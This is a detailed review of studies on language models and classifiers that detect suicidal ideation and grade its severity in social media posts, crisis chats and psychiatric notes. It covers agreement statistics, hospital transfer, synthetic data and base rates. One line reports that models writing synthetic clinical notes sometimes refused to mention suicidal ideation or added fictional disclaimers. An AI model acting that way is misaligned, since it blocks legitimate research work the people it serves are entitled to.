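Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the quadratic version used here, an error of one level costs 1, an error of two levels costs 4, and so on:

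weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error expected by chance)

Claude's average squared error was 1.04, and the published kappa implies that chance would give about 8.4. The chance figure is large because the posts range from irrelevant ones to accounts of suicide attempts. On posts this varied, a model that was wrong by exactly one level every time would also have a weighted kappa of about 0.88, with an accuracy of zero. Weighted kappa is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can separate neighboring levels, and it isn't comparable with the annotators' 0.82 if that figure is an unweighted kappa.

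Patil and colleagues report that most errors were between adjacent levels, though an average error of 1.5 to 1.8 levels means that many were larger. Claude often confused levels 1 and 2. Both Claude and o3-mini confused levels 3 and 4, which differ only in intent, and the researchers point out that users often do not state their intent. Gemini and Llama confused level 5, a plan with intent, with level 6, an act or preparation. Errors went in both directions, but Gemini and Pixtral tended to rate posts too high at the bottom of the scale, finding mild ideation in posts that the annotators had marked as unrelated to suicide.

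Some of the confusion probably comes from the prompt, which left out the screener's time periods and examples. In one sample post, a user describes an overdose a year earlier and now asks about methods. Three models rated the post 6, Llama rated it 5 and Gemini rated it 4. Llama and Gemini both wrote under question 6 that there was no current preparation, although the question as worded covers any past act. Gemini did mention the earlier attempt, but under question 2.

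The numbering ranks ideation and behavior on one scale, as the 2019 Reddit labels do. An attempt from years ago scores 6 and a current plan with intent scores 5, but under the emergency department's triage rules the old attempt is moderate risk and the current plan is high risk.

In this study, generative models with the scale in their prompt agreed with human readers better than an SVM did. Patil and colleagues didn't test a prompt without the scale, so we can't tell how much it contributed. They also had no answers from the users themselves.

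### Crisis chats, journal entries and psychiatric notes

Three other studies compared models with mental health professionals, though none used the C-SSRS. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used chats from krisenchat, the German youth crisis service. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) used journal entries that a model had written to resemble those of patients. The nearest test on real psychiatric notes is *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins study of depression.

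| | Crisis chats | Journal entries | Psychiatric notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 100 | 125 | 77 |
| Scale | Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk (NGASR), 16 risk factors | None prescribed; no, low, moderate or high risk | Clinical Global Impression–Severity (CGI-S), 1 to 7 |
| Human raters | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Agreement among raters | Krippendorff's alpha 0.63 to 0.91, depending on risk level | Fleiss' kappa 0.54 | Weighted kappa 0.77 to 0.78 |
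| Model's agreement with raters | Adjusted alpha 0.30 to 0.75 | Exact match on 65.6% | Weighted kappa 0.85 |
| Main direction of error | Too low | Too high at the low end | Too high |

The crisis-chat results came from Mixtral-8x7B, a model released in 2023, which rated one risk factor at a time at temperature 0, with no examples in the prompt. It found only 5 percent of high-risk cases, 6 percent of very-high-risk cases and 4 percent of suicide plans. With examples in the prompt, it found 48 percent of high-risk cases and 31 percent of very-high-risk cases.

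The NGASR adds points for each risk factor present, including three for a suicide plan, so each factor the model misses lowers the total. Mixtral could easily miss one because it received only the five excerpts that software selected as most similar to the question. If the young person mentioned a plan elsewhere in the chat, the model would not see it. Some errors were clearly the model's own, however. In one case, it generated an explanation stating that the patient had confirmed having a plan but concluding that there was no current suicidal ideation.

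An agreement statistic should be checked against sensitivity. For the very-high-risk group, Thomas and colleagues report an alpha of 0.75 after adjusting for how well the humans agreed with each other. But a model that finds 6 percent of the 25 chats in that group, and raises no false alarms among the other 75, agrees with the raters mainly because most chats are not in the group. An ordinary kappa for that result would be about 0.1.

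Holley and colleagues told their five clinicians to rely on their own training rather than a particular screening protocol. The clinicians often disagreed, and their kappa was only 0.12 on the 42 entries where they felt least confident. Five OpenAI models, with their answers combined, rated 31 entries "no risk", compared with 55 in the clinicians' consensus. Additional "low risk" ratings made up most of the difference.

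When the team reduced the ratings to a decision on whether to intervene, the models matched the consensus on 92 percent of entries (Cohen's kappa 0.84). They missed 3 of the 50 entries that called for intervention and flagged 7 of the other 75. These are good results without a named suicide scale, but GPT-4o mini wrote the entries and was one of the five models that rated them. Real patients' writing may be harder for a model to interpret than text written by a model from the same family.

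The Johns Hopkins study provides the strongest evidence of the three about clinical notes. Its psychiatrists and models used the same written rubric for depression severity. Li and colleagues first tried the prompt on 70 notes outside the test set and found that it handled changes over time badly, such as when a patient had been depressed for weeks but was now improving. They added an instruction to prioritize the patient's current state and kept that wording for the test.

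GPT-4o matched the psychiatrists' average on 46 of the 77 notes. It rated 22 too high and 9 too low, and only one error was more than one point. The team rounded the average up where necessary, which, if anything, makes the over-rating look smaller. GPT-4o tended to rate too high when one or two striking findings outweighed a milder overall picture, or when the note mentioned anxiety. Adding six example notes did not help. Llama 4, which a hospital can download and run itself, reached a weighted kappa of only 0.70.

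GPT-4o did much worse on short notes. Its weighted kappa was 0.72 for notes below the median of 1,007 words and 0.92 for the rest. Missing information would probably affect a Columbia rating more than a CGI-S rating, because CGI-S is a single overall impression that can draw on the whole note. Leaving out one sentence about intent may not change the overall impression of a patient's depression, but it can affect whether the patient is rated at level 3 or 4 on the Columbia scale.

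### When the text gives no answer

The Columbia scale's developers validated it as a set of questions put to a person. A "no" means somebody asked the question and the patient answered no. When a note doesn't mention an item, the patient may have denied it, but the clinician may also have never asked or not written down the answer. A model that fills these gaps with "no" will rate some patients too low, and human readers who do the same will agree with it.

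Answers can be missing even when trained staff use the scale. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026), operators at Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline recorded the five ideation items during calls. They had separate codes for items they had not asked, items they skipped under the scale's rules, and items the caller did not answer. Of 438 calls with at least one recorded item, only 280 had all five. Some gaps are harmless, since an operator who hears "no" to question 2 is supposed to skip the next three.

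Ma and colleagues needed a yes-or-no label for high risk, meaning a method, intent or plan. They labeled a call positive if any of those three items was present, even if others were missing. If an item was missing and all the recorded ones were absent, they treated the label as unknown and dropped the call. They used the same rule for a second label that covered the two lower items. Counting missing items as absent would have kept another 32 calls for the lower label and 16 for high risk, but it would have mislabeled some of those calls as negative in the training data.

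This rule works for a yes-or-no label because one "yes" determines the label, but it doesn't work for the severity level, which depends on the highest "yes". In the invented note, the answer to question 3 is "yes", but the level is unknown until somebody answers questions 4 and 5. A model could report "at least 3" in such cases, which is less convenient than a single number but accurate.

A transcript of a call in which the operator asks the scale's questions is more likely to contain the answers. After fine-tuning on English translations of the Lebanese calls, a 70-billion-parameter Llama found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set, measured against what the operators had recorded. The test set is small, but its labels come from an interviewer's use of the scale, unlike those for the Reddit posts and in the three studies above.

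Supporters of rubric prompting can reply that separate answers let a reviewer see where the model went wrong, which a bare "level 4" does not. In the sample Reddit post, the separate answers show that Gemini and Llama answered question 6 as if it were about the present. A team can also run several models on the same questions and reword the ones on which the models disagree most.

This is a good reason to collect an answer for each question, but the format has to distinguish a denial from no mention of the subject, which the template in the Reddit study did not do. In another sample post, a user says they briefly considered suicide but are not actively suicidal now. Under the question on intent, o3-mini recorded the denial, while Claude wrote "N/A", the same entry it would use if the user had not mentioned intent.

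The quoted evidence also needs checking. On the post about the earlier overdose, Claude cited "I can't take it anymore" as evidence of intent, but those words express despair, not an intention to act. A reviewer can spot that mistake but can't recover an answer that was never recorded.

A system can ask the person directly if they are still available. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot in which one model talks to the user, a second checks for signs of risk, and a third works through a structured risk assessment. The chatbot completed the full assessment in most of their simulated conversations. Asking directly removes the problem of silence in new conversations, although a user may still decline to answer. It does not help with notes already on file.

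### Prompts with and without the scale

For suicide risk, *Beyond the Flag* comes closest to comparing prompts with and without the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a psychiatrist's rubric based on the C-SSRS, reached a macro F1 of 0.56 on 516 Reddit posts. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for self-harm content without clinical definitions, reached 0.40.

The two systems differ in much more than the rubric, and the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the rubric's effect. The same psychiatrist wrote the rubric, the labels and the prompt, so part of the advantage may come from matching one person's judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.51 and 0.53 with three versions of the prompt, but all three contained detailed clinical instructions. Even when the prompt instructed it to choose the higher level when in doubt, it identified only 94 of the 212 posts in the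 most severe category.

The researchers say they did not test a prompt that names the scale without defining it. They mention a companion study that compares such a prompt with one that includes definitions, using other data, but they do not rely on its results. The comparison matters because a model may already have learned a well-known scale from its training text. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) reports that its model could not reliably list the 24 items of the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale until the prompt included the interviewer's manual. The paper also notes that studies of a common depression questionnaire usually do not need to supply its definitions. The C-SSRS may be more like that questionnaire because it is so widely available online.

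A controlled comparison does exist for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the symptom scores of 1,437 people from recorded interviews, then compared the estimates with those people's questionnaire answers. The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that estimated the total score directly, without being given examples.

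| Added to the prompt | Correlation with own answers | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.443 | 11.0 |
| Definitions of the symptom groups | 0.463 | 10.0 |
| The questionnaire's items | 0.452 | 10.4 |
| Context of the study | 0.470 | 9.7 |
| Information on how scores are distributed | 0.452 | 7.8 |

Definitions and items made the estimates slightly more accurate but barely changed how well the model ranked people by severity. Telling the model how scores are usually distributed reduced error the most, although that information doesn't describe the symptoms. If the same holds for the Columbia scale, including it in a prompt would help more by showing the model how to use the numbers than by helping it recognize suicidal thoughts. But PTSD scores come from many symptoms, while the Columbia level can depend on a single distinction that a definition makes clear, so definitions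 could help more with the Columbia scale.

No published study appears to have compared prompts with and without the C-SSRS rubric on clinical notes. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if a team omits or changes the rubric, but they did not test a prompt without one. A hospital that records patients' answers to the screener could run the experiment cheaply. After removing any copy of the screening result from the notes, it would give one model the same notes with three prompts: one that asks only for a severity rating from 0 to 5, one that names the scale, and one that contains the full questions. It would then score the ratings from each prompt against the patients' recorded answers.

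## Errors when the text, hospital or patient group changes

Most of the teams described so far tested their models on text from the same source as the training text. Their scores may not hold for another hospital, another kind of writing or another group of patients. A score can fall even if the model handles every type of sentence as well as before. Suppose a model finds 95 percent of past attempts that clinicians introduce with "history of", but only 40 percent of those they enter with a date ("overdose 3/14"). Where clinicians use dates for 10 percent of attempts and "history of" for the rest, recall is about 90 percent. Where they use dates for 60 percent, it is 62 percent.

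### One man in a post and in a note

Suppose a man writes this on a forum late at night:

> can't sleep again. my brother keeps ringing and i just watch it ring. gave the dog to my neighbour, told her it's for a week. keep thinking how quiet it would be if i wasn't here.

Two days later his psychiatrist writes a note, copying part of the history from an older one:

> 34M, MDD, f/u. Sleep poor, mood low. Passive SI, denies plan/intent. Hx OD 2019. FHx: mother, suicide. Continue sertraline.

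(MDD is major depressive disorder, SI is suicidal ideation, OD is an overdose, and Hx and FHx are personal and family history.)

| Cue | Post | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to be dead | "how quiet it would be if i wasn't here" | "Passive SI" |
| Possible preparation | He gave his dog away | Missing |
| Withdrawal from family | He ignores his brother's calls | Missing |
| Denial | None | "denies plan/intent" |
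| Earlier overdose | None | 2019, intent not stated |
| Another person's suicide | None | His mother's |

A model trained on posts has learned from first-person accounts of distress, but the psychiatrist has reduced this one to two words, one of them an abbreviation that forum users seldom use. The training data also contains few denials, because few people post on r/SuicideWatch to say that they have no plan. In clinical notes, suicide-related terms are often a poor guide to ideation, and most of the notes in Cusick's test contained such terms but no current ideation. A model trained on notes would also have trouble with the post, because it contains none of the usual clinical terms.

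Clinical notes and social media posts also differ in subject matter. *Comparing Suicide Risk Insights derived from Clinical and Social Media data* (2020) compared 13.8 million outpatient notes from Weill Cornell with about 30,000 posts by 2,180 r/SuicideWatch users. Software clustered similar texts and matched each cluster to the nearest item on a list of risk factors.

| Risk factor | Notes (%) | Posts (%) |
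|---|---|---|
| Depressive feelings | 24.3 | 11.6 |
| Psychological disorders | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| Drug abuse | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| Suicide of someone else | 12.6 | No share given |
| Suicidal ideation | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| Gun ownership | No share given | 17.4 |
| Self-harm | No share given | 14.6 |
| Bullying | No share given | 13.2 |

The shares for each source add up to about 100 percent, so they measure the relative sizes of topics, not the proportion of people affected. The populations also differ, since the notes covered anyone with major depression or an antidepressant prescription, whereas the posts came from people who seemed suicidal. The researchers also removed posts containing negations, which their method represented badly, so the comparison leaves out one of the main differences between the two kinds of text.

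No published study appears to have trained an ideation classifier on social media posts and then scored it on clinical notes without retraining. The Houston result for MentalBERT comes closest, but the team fine-tuned that model on psychiatric evaluations after its pretraining on Reddit. Models can fail to generalise even between social media sites, as the title of *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) indicates. The paper lists several remedies, such as further pretraining on text from the new source, and notes that researchers rarely evaluate them in mental health.

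### One set of rules at three hospitals

The evidence on moving a tool between hospitals is better. In *Detection of Personal and Family History of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, Adekkanattu, Furmanchuk and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for finding such histories using 1,000 notes from Weill Cornell in New York. They then ran the rules on 301 other notes from Weill Cornell, 400 from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago and 400 from the University of Florida. Recall in the table is the share of notes with a relevant history that the rules found. All the recall figures except Northwestern's are estimates based on accuracy, average precision and average recall, which together roughly determine how many such notes the rules found.

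| | Weill Cornell (home) | Northwestern | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Personal history, published F1 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Personal history, recall | About 0.85 | 0.69 | About 0.25 |
| Family history, accuracy | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Family history, published F1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Family history, recall | About 0.65 | 0.44 | About 0.25 |

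Florida had the highest accuracy on both tasks and the lowest recall. Few of its notes contained either kind of history, so the rules could miss three-quarters of those that did and still classify most notes correctly.

The published F1 scores make the drop at Northwestern look larger than it is. They are all labelled as macro averages, but a macro recall of 0.44 would limit accuracy to 0.88, and the reported accuracy is 0.91. Northwestern's scores are therefore probably for positive notes alone. Its macro F1 would then be about 0.76 for both kinds of history, only slightly below New York's.

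At Northwestern, most of the missed histories were dated entries such as "suicide attempt" followed by a year. The rules relied on phrases like "history of", which these entries lacked, although the year also showed that the attempt was in the past. Northwestern's notes also mixed free text with templates, which the rules did not account for. In Florida, the patients had opioid prescriptions and nearly all the notes came from clinicians outside psychiatry. Adekkanattu and colleagues acknowledge that their word list missed expressions particular to the other sites.

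They also tested two transformers, BioClinicalBERT and GatorTron, a larger model pretrained on notes from Florida. For personal history, GatorTron's F1 was 0.92 in New York, 0.78 in Chicago and 0.83 in Florida, and BioClinicalBERT's was 0.88, 0.73 and 0.88. The researchers describe the transformers as more robust than the rules. But they fine-tuned each transformer on labeled notes from the hospital where they tested it, so the scores show how well the models could be adapted to each hospital. How the New York versions would have done elsewhere is unknown.

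The transformer scores are also weighted averages, in which the more common class counts for more. Only 12 of the 341 Florida patients had a documented family history. A model that never flagged a family history would still have a weighted F1 of about 0.95, so the transformers' 1.00 is less impressive than it looks. Both transformers received only the words surrounding terms from a dictionary based on the New York rules. If a clinician in Chicago used an expression missing from that dictionary, fine-tuning could not help, because the model never received the passage.

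Both transformers did worst on personal history at Northwestern, where the annotators also agreed least before discussing their differences (kappa 0.75, compared with 0.89 in New York). Some of the drop in the models' performance may therefore come from ambiguous notes.

### Five Paris hospitals outside the training set

A transfer test needs a model that was not trained on the new hospital's labels. Bey, Cohen and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *Natural language processing of multi-hospital electronic health records for public health surveillance*. To count hospital stays caused by suicide attempts at 15 university hospitals in the Paris area, they used labeled records from ten of the hospitals for training and from the other five for validation.

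The system first searches the records for terms related to suicide attempts. A French RoBERTa-type model then checks each mention in the discharge summary and rejects those that are negated, hypothetical, historical, reported speech or about someone else. The system counts a stay as involving a suicide attempt if it has at least one valid mention. The training labels covered 1,571 mentions from 465 stays.

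At the five validation hospitals, precision with the neural network was 0.85 for stays before the COVID-19 pandemic and 0.86 for later ones. With hand-written rules in its place, precision was 0.51 and 0.52. The network was clearly better at rejecting false mentions at hospitals it had not been trained on, but the rules flagged additional stays and may have found some attempts that the network missed.

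The article gives neither precision nor recall for the ten training hospitals, so it is unknown how much performance the system lost in the move. The system flagged only about 0.5 percent of stays, so to measure recall, reviewers would have had to read roughly 10,000 random summaries to find 50 cases. The reported precision figures come from 162 summaries, and two clinicians independently labeled only 15 of them. They agreed on 13, apparently including only one that both considered a false detection.

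The Paris hospitals belong to one organization and share a data warehouse, so transferring a system between them was easier than transferring one from New York to Florida. The system also excluded stays that involved only suicidal ideation. An attempt serious enough for admission is usually the main subject of the discharge summary, while ideation may take up half a sentence.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) points out that suicide prediction models can also become less reliable within one health system as coding practices and the frequency of cases change. Precision in Paris stayed stable after the pandemic began, which is mildly reassuring on this point, at least for attempts.

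### When a topic stands in for ideation

A model can perform well on data like its training data by relying on a feature that only accompanies suicidal ideation there. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose 80 percent of suicidal posts mention depression and 10 percent of other posts do. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that flags every mention of depression would be right 85 percent of the time. On a psychiatric ward where 90 percent of notes mention depression, whether or not the patient has suicidal thoughts, the same model would flag 90 percent of the patients without ideation.

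Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025), in *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, looked for conditions that could produce such shortcuts. In the University of Maryland's Reddit dataset, which has the four risk levels described earlier, their software matched 115 texts to depression, 52 to anxiety, and none to immigration or the death of a loved one. It is hard to believe that no text in a collection of this kind concerned the death of a loved one. The zero is probably partly due to the software looking for the topic that each text most resembled.

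The team then had GPT-3.5 write posts on 23 risk factors from the psychology literature. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on three training sets and tested each version on both kinds of post. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training posts | Reddit test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Synthetic | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic and some Reddit | 0.91 | 0.90 |

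The Reddit model's drop to 0.70 may reflect a reliance on familiar topics. But GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic posts, so the change in writing style could also explain the drop, and a model trained on GPT-3.5's prose has an advantage on that test. Testing the models on real posts about immigration or bereavement would separate the two explanations. The improvement on the Reddit test is also small, from 0.87 to 0.88 accuracy, which is about one extra correct answer if the test set was a fifth of the 490 texts.

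In a follow-up, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined how ALBERT represents these topics internally. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each of the model's 768-number vectors as a combination of a few features from a set of 4,096. For each topic, they averaged the features over synthetic posts on that topic, did the same for unrelated Reddit posts, and measured the distance between the two averages, a and b:

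cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here the distance is 0 if both averages have the same pattern of features and 1 if they have none in common.

| Topic | Trained on Reddit | Trained with synthetic posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Hopelessness | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Relationship problems | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Anxiety | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Racism | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Immigration | 0.02 | 0.20 |

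Adding synthetic posts made most topics more distinct, including racism and immigration, which the Reddit data hardly covered. Lack of coverage doesn't explain the whole pattern, because anxiety was the second most common psychological condition detected in the Reddit data, yet the model trained on that data barely separated it from unrelated posts. All the topic posts were synthetic and all the unrelated ones were real, so a model that had learned to recognize GPT-3.5's style would also show larger distances for almost any topic.

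A model can also represent a topic distinctly without that representation affecting its answer. Ghanadian and colleagues worry that classifiers depend too heavily on depression and similar topics, but they did not measure how any topic affects the predictions. They propose measuring this by amplifying or suppressing individual features.

A simpler test on clinical notes would be to compare false-alarm rates for depressed and non-depressed patients who have no suicidal thoughts. Treating depression as a sign of suicidal ideation may also have contributed to ScANER's false alarms for ideation, along with its confusion of past and present.

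### Ideation expressed indirectly

A model that depends on explicit words should do badly when people avoid them. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* tests this with 1,308 short texts that hint at suicidal thoughts. For each text, Li and colleagues combined a pattern of thinking, such as treating one failure as proof of worthlessness, with a stressful situation, such as a factory closure. A language model turned each combination into a first-person text, which the team kept only if two annotators agreed that it contained suicidal ideation.

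The study then sent the texts to eight language models as ordinary messages, without asking whether the writer was suicidal, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a suitable reply to 86 percent of the texts, GPT-4o mini to 59 percent and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 36 percent. A suitable reply had to avoid generic reassurance and encourage the person to seek support, among other things. A model could therefore recognize the danger and still fail, or pass with kind advice that would suit anyone who was unhappy.

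Adding a warning to the prompt that the person had "existential concerns" lowered the rate of harmful replies for seven of the eight models, but it also lowered the rate of suitable replies for six. DeepSeek-R1's rate of suitable replies fell from 61 to 34 percent. This mixed result also suggests that the grades measure more than detection.

Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, asked for a yes-or-no answer on a version of the dataset with 1,605 texts. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish posts on r/SuicideWatch from those on r/teenagers, and used prompts that varied in how they told GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini to approach risk.

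| Model | Recall, Reddit (%) | Recall, implicit texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced expert prompt | 84.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5, skeptical prompt | 89.9 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5, highly sensitive prompt | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, balanced expert prompt | 90.5 | 94.0 |

Rewording the prompt reduced the share of implicit texts that GPT-5 missed from nearly half to almost none. But all 1,605 texts are positive, so a program that always answered "suicidal" would score 100 percent. On the Reddit test, where half the posts are non-suicidal, GPT-5 with the more sensitive prompt had an F1 of 71 percent, which implies a precision of about 55 percent and false alarms on roughly four in five of the non-suicidal posts.

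BERT's smaller drop has at least two possible causes besides the indirect language. The team limited BERT's input to 256 tokens, but the implicit texts average 420, so the model often did not receive the end of the text. Its training labels also came from the forum where each post appeared, so it may have learned to distinguish adult despair from teenage conversation. That would let it label many of the implicit texts correctly without detecting suicidal ideation.

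Machine-written hints are at best a rough substitute for real ones. The generator started from a list of known thought patterns, and the annotators discarded any text they couldn't agree on, which probably removed the most ambiguous examples. In clinical notes, a hint usually reaches the model only after a clinician has interpreted it. If a patient says that everyone would manage fine without her, the note may contain her words, the phrase "passive SI" or no mention of the remark.

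### What synthetic notes can replace

Real psychiatric notes are hard to share, so researchers would like to use artificial ones. *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, to write assessments, letters, referrals and care plans for 12,960 invented patients. The patients covered every combination of eight characteristics, including age, ethnicity, diagnosis and risks such as suicidal ideation. A professor of mental health nursing on the team examined a sample of 192 texts.

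The expert found the structure and terminology broadly right and most of the patients realistic, but many details were wrong:

- Referral letters explained what an antidepressant does, which a psychiatrist reading the letter would already know.
- Some texts resembled evidence for a court, and some letters were addressed to one.
- Llama wrote that a patient had received "antipsychotics" without naming a drug, and often suggested doses at or above the top of the usual range.
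- Both models sometimes refused to write a note that mentioned suicidal ideation, or added that the report was fictional.

Despite these faults, a hospital can use synthetic notes to check that its software runs, that a model's replies have the right format, or that changing one detail of a patient does not change the label. It cannot use them to estimate a model's accuracy on its own records. The models that wrote the notes had probably seen few real ones in training, and Sharoff and colleagues think they imitated textbooks, research papers and legal reports instead. A model would learn little from such sources about the hurried shorthand, copied history and contradictory entries that cause many of the errors on real notes.

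The invented patients' characteristics are not reliable labels either. Suicidal ideation was a listed risk for only a fifth of the patients, but the word "suicidal" appears 164,780 times in Llama's texts. If it appeared only in the texts about that fifth, each would contain it about 16 times on average. Llama very likely used the word for other patients too, perhaps only to say that they had no suicidal ideation, so somebody would still have to read and label the texts.

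### Measured and presumed differences between patients

The pediatric emergency study in Los Angeles compared its classifiers' performance across groups of children and found large gaps when it relied on codes. Few other studies of clinical notes have done this. Adekkanattu and colleagues report that 36 percent of their Florida patients were Black, compared with 7.5 percent in New York, but they give no scores by race. The low recall in Florida can't be attributed to race, because the patients' conditions, the clinicians' specialties and the types of note also differed.

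The Paris study has a similar gap because it reports precision for each period but not by age or sex. Its main finding is that suicide attempts rose faster after the pandemic began, especially among girls aged 8 to 17. If clinicians had begun to describe girls' attempts more explicitly, the system would have found more of them even if the number of attempts had not increased. Bey and colleagues note that other studies found the same rise, which makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

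Ghanadian and colleagues argue that models trained on Reddit will do worse on posts about racism or sexual-minority stigma because such posts are rare in the training data. This is plausible, but they report a single score for all the synthetic posts rather than one for each topic. They also don't know who wrote the Reddit posts, and a post's topic is a weak proxy for its writer's background.

Stigmatizing language in notes could also cause errors. A clinician who doubts a patient may write "claims to be suicidal" or "attention-seeking" where a colleague would write "reports suicidal thoughts". If clinicians used the doubtful wording more often for some groups, and annotators then labeled those notes negative, a model would learn to give less weight to those patients' statements. No published study appears to have measured this effect on an ideation classifier. Replacing only the word "reports"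 with "claims" in a set of real notes would show whether the wording changes a given model's predictions.

Sharoff and colleagues measured ethnic bias in clinical notes written by language models. Llama mentioned marijuana about 24 times as often per patient for Afro-Caribbean patients as for White British patients whose other details were identical (1,189 mentions against 25, with twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients). It mentioned cocaine 3.6 times as often. Mistral mentioned marijuana 1.5 times as often for Afro-Caribbean patients, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the model. Llama also tended to repeat whole passages, which could inflate its counts. A classifier trained on these notes could learn to associate ethnicity with drug use, but the team did not train one.

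## From detected ideation to prediction and clinical use

A detection model classifies whether an existing note describes suicidal ideation, and a clinician can check the result by reading the note. No such check is possible when a prediction model estimates whether a patient will later attempt suicide or die, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. The two kinds of model often use the same notes and neural networks, but a high score on detection is a poor guide to performance on prediction.

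The Florida team's convolutional network detected coded self-harm events with an AUROC of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.94. The team also tried to predict a patient's first such event using notes from one to six months before it. For this task, *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* reports an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 and an F1 of 0.61 to 0.64. A third of the test patients had a later event, so flagging everyone would have given an F1 of 0.50.

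Even the lower scores may be too favorable. In the prediction data, patients who later harmed themselves averaged 36 notes each, while comparison patients averaged 164. The team joined each patient's notes into one text of up to 10,000 words, so text length could have helped the network distinguish the groups.

### The same model at three base rates

The base rate is the share of people in a group who have the outcome. It determines how many of a model's flags are correct:

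precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this formula to 100,000 people and a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90.

| Base rate | True cases | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 69% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 9,800 | 16% |
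| 0.05% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 9,995 | 0.45% |

In the last row, staff would have to follow up about 223 people for each true case. The model's error rates are the same in every row, but the outcome is much rarer in this one, so there are more false positives for each true case.

Suicidal ideation can be common in a clinic where suicide is rare. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, a study of 1,000 referrals to general adult psychiatry in the British health service, found that 47.4 percent of patients reported suicidal ideation at assessment. The suicide rate was 66 per 100,000 episodes of care. At these rates, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 for each outcome, 89 percent of flags for ideation would be correct, compared with 0.6 percent of flags for suicide.

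### What ideation reveals about later suicide

One way to turn a detector into a predictor of suicide is to treat everyone with documented ideation as at risk. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed ideation and whether they later died by suicide. Overall, ideation had a sensitivity of 41 percent and specificity of 86 percent. The results differed between psychiatric patients and other groups, such as people in primary care.

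| | Psychiatric patients | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 81% | 96% |
| People with ideation who later died by suicide | 3.9% | 0.3% |

The last row comes from the studies that followed a whole group over time, for an average of about nine years.

According to these figures, even if a transformer found every expression of ideation in the notes and made no mistakes, a hospital that used that label to predict suicide would still miss about 59 of every 100 deaths. This estimate is approximate, because sensitivity in the individual studies ranged from 0 to 97 percent. It also applies only to the ideation label, and a model that uses the whole note could pick up other signs of risk.

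Grading the severity of suicidal ideation, as the Columbia scale does, seems to be more informative than a yes-or-no label. McHugh and colleagues found that the odds of later suicide were 8.5 times as high in people with suicide plans as in people without them, and 3.0 times as high in people with a wish to die as in people without one. However, these estimates come from only four studies of plans and two of a wish to die.

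Many patients also conceal suicidal thoughts. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies. About half of those who died by suicide had denied ideation in the preceding week or month, as had 30 percent of those who attempted it. In one of the studies, nearly 60 percent of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later.

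A model that labels "denies suicidal ideation" as negative has classified the note correctly, and a psychiatrist reading the chart would agree, but the patient may still be having suicidal thoughts. Chart review cannot reveal this kind of error, so the detection scores do not reflect it.

### How well Columbia answers predict attempts and deaths

Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, followed 18,684 patients who attended Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department. Trained staff asked the screener's questions on arrival, and the team later checked the national register of deaths. The best cut-off was level 3 (thoughts of suicide with a method in mind), which had a specificity of 75.6 percent for all three follow-up periods.

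| Follow-up | Suicides | AUROC of the ideation level | Sensitivity at level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 13 | 0.72 | 56.5% |
| One month | 30 | 0.69 | 53.9% |
| One year | 107 | 0.62 | 41.4% |

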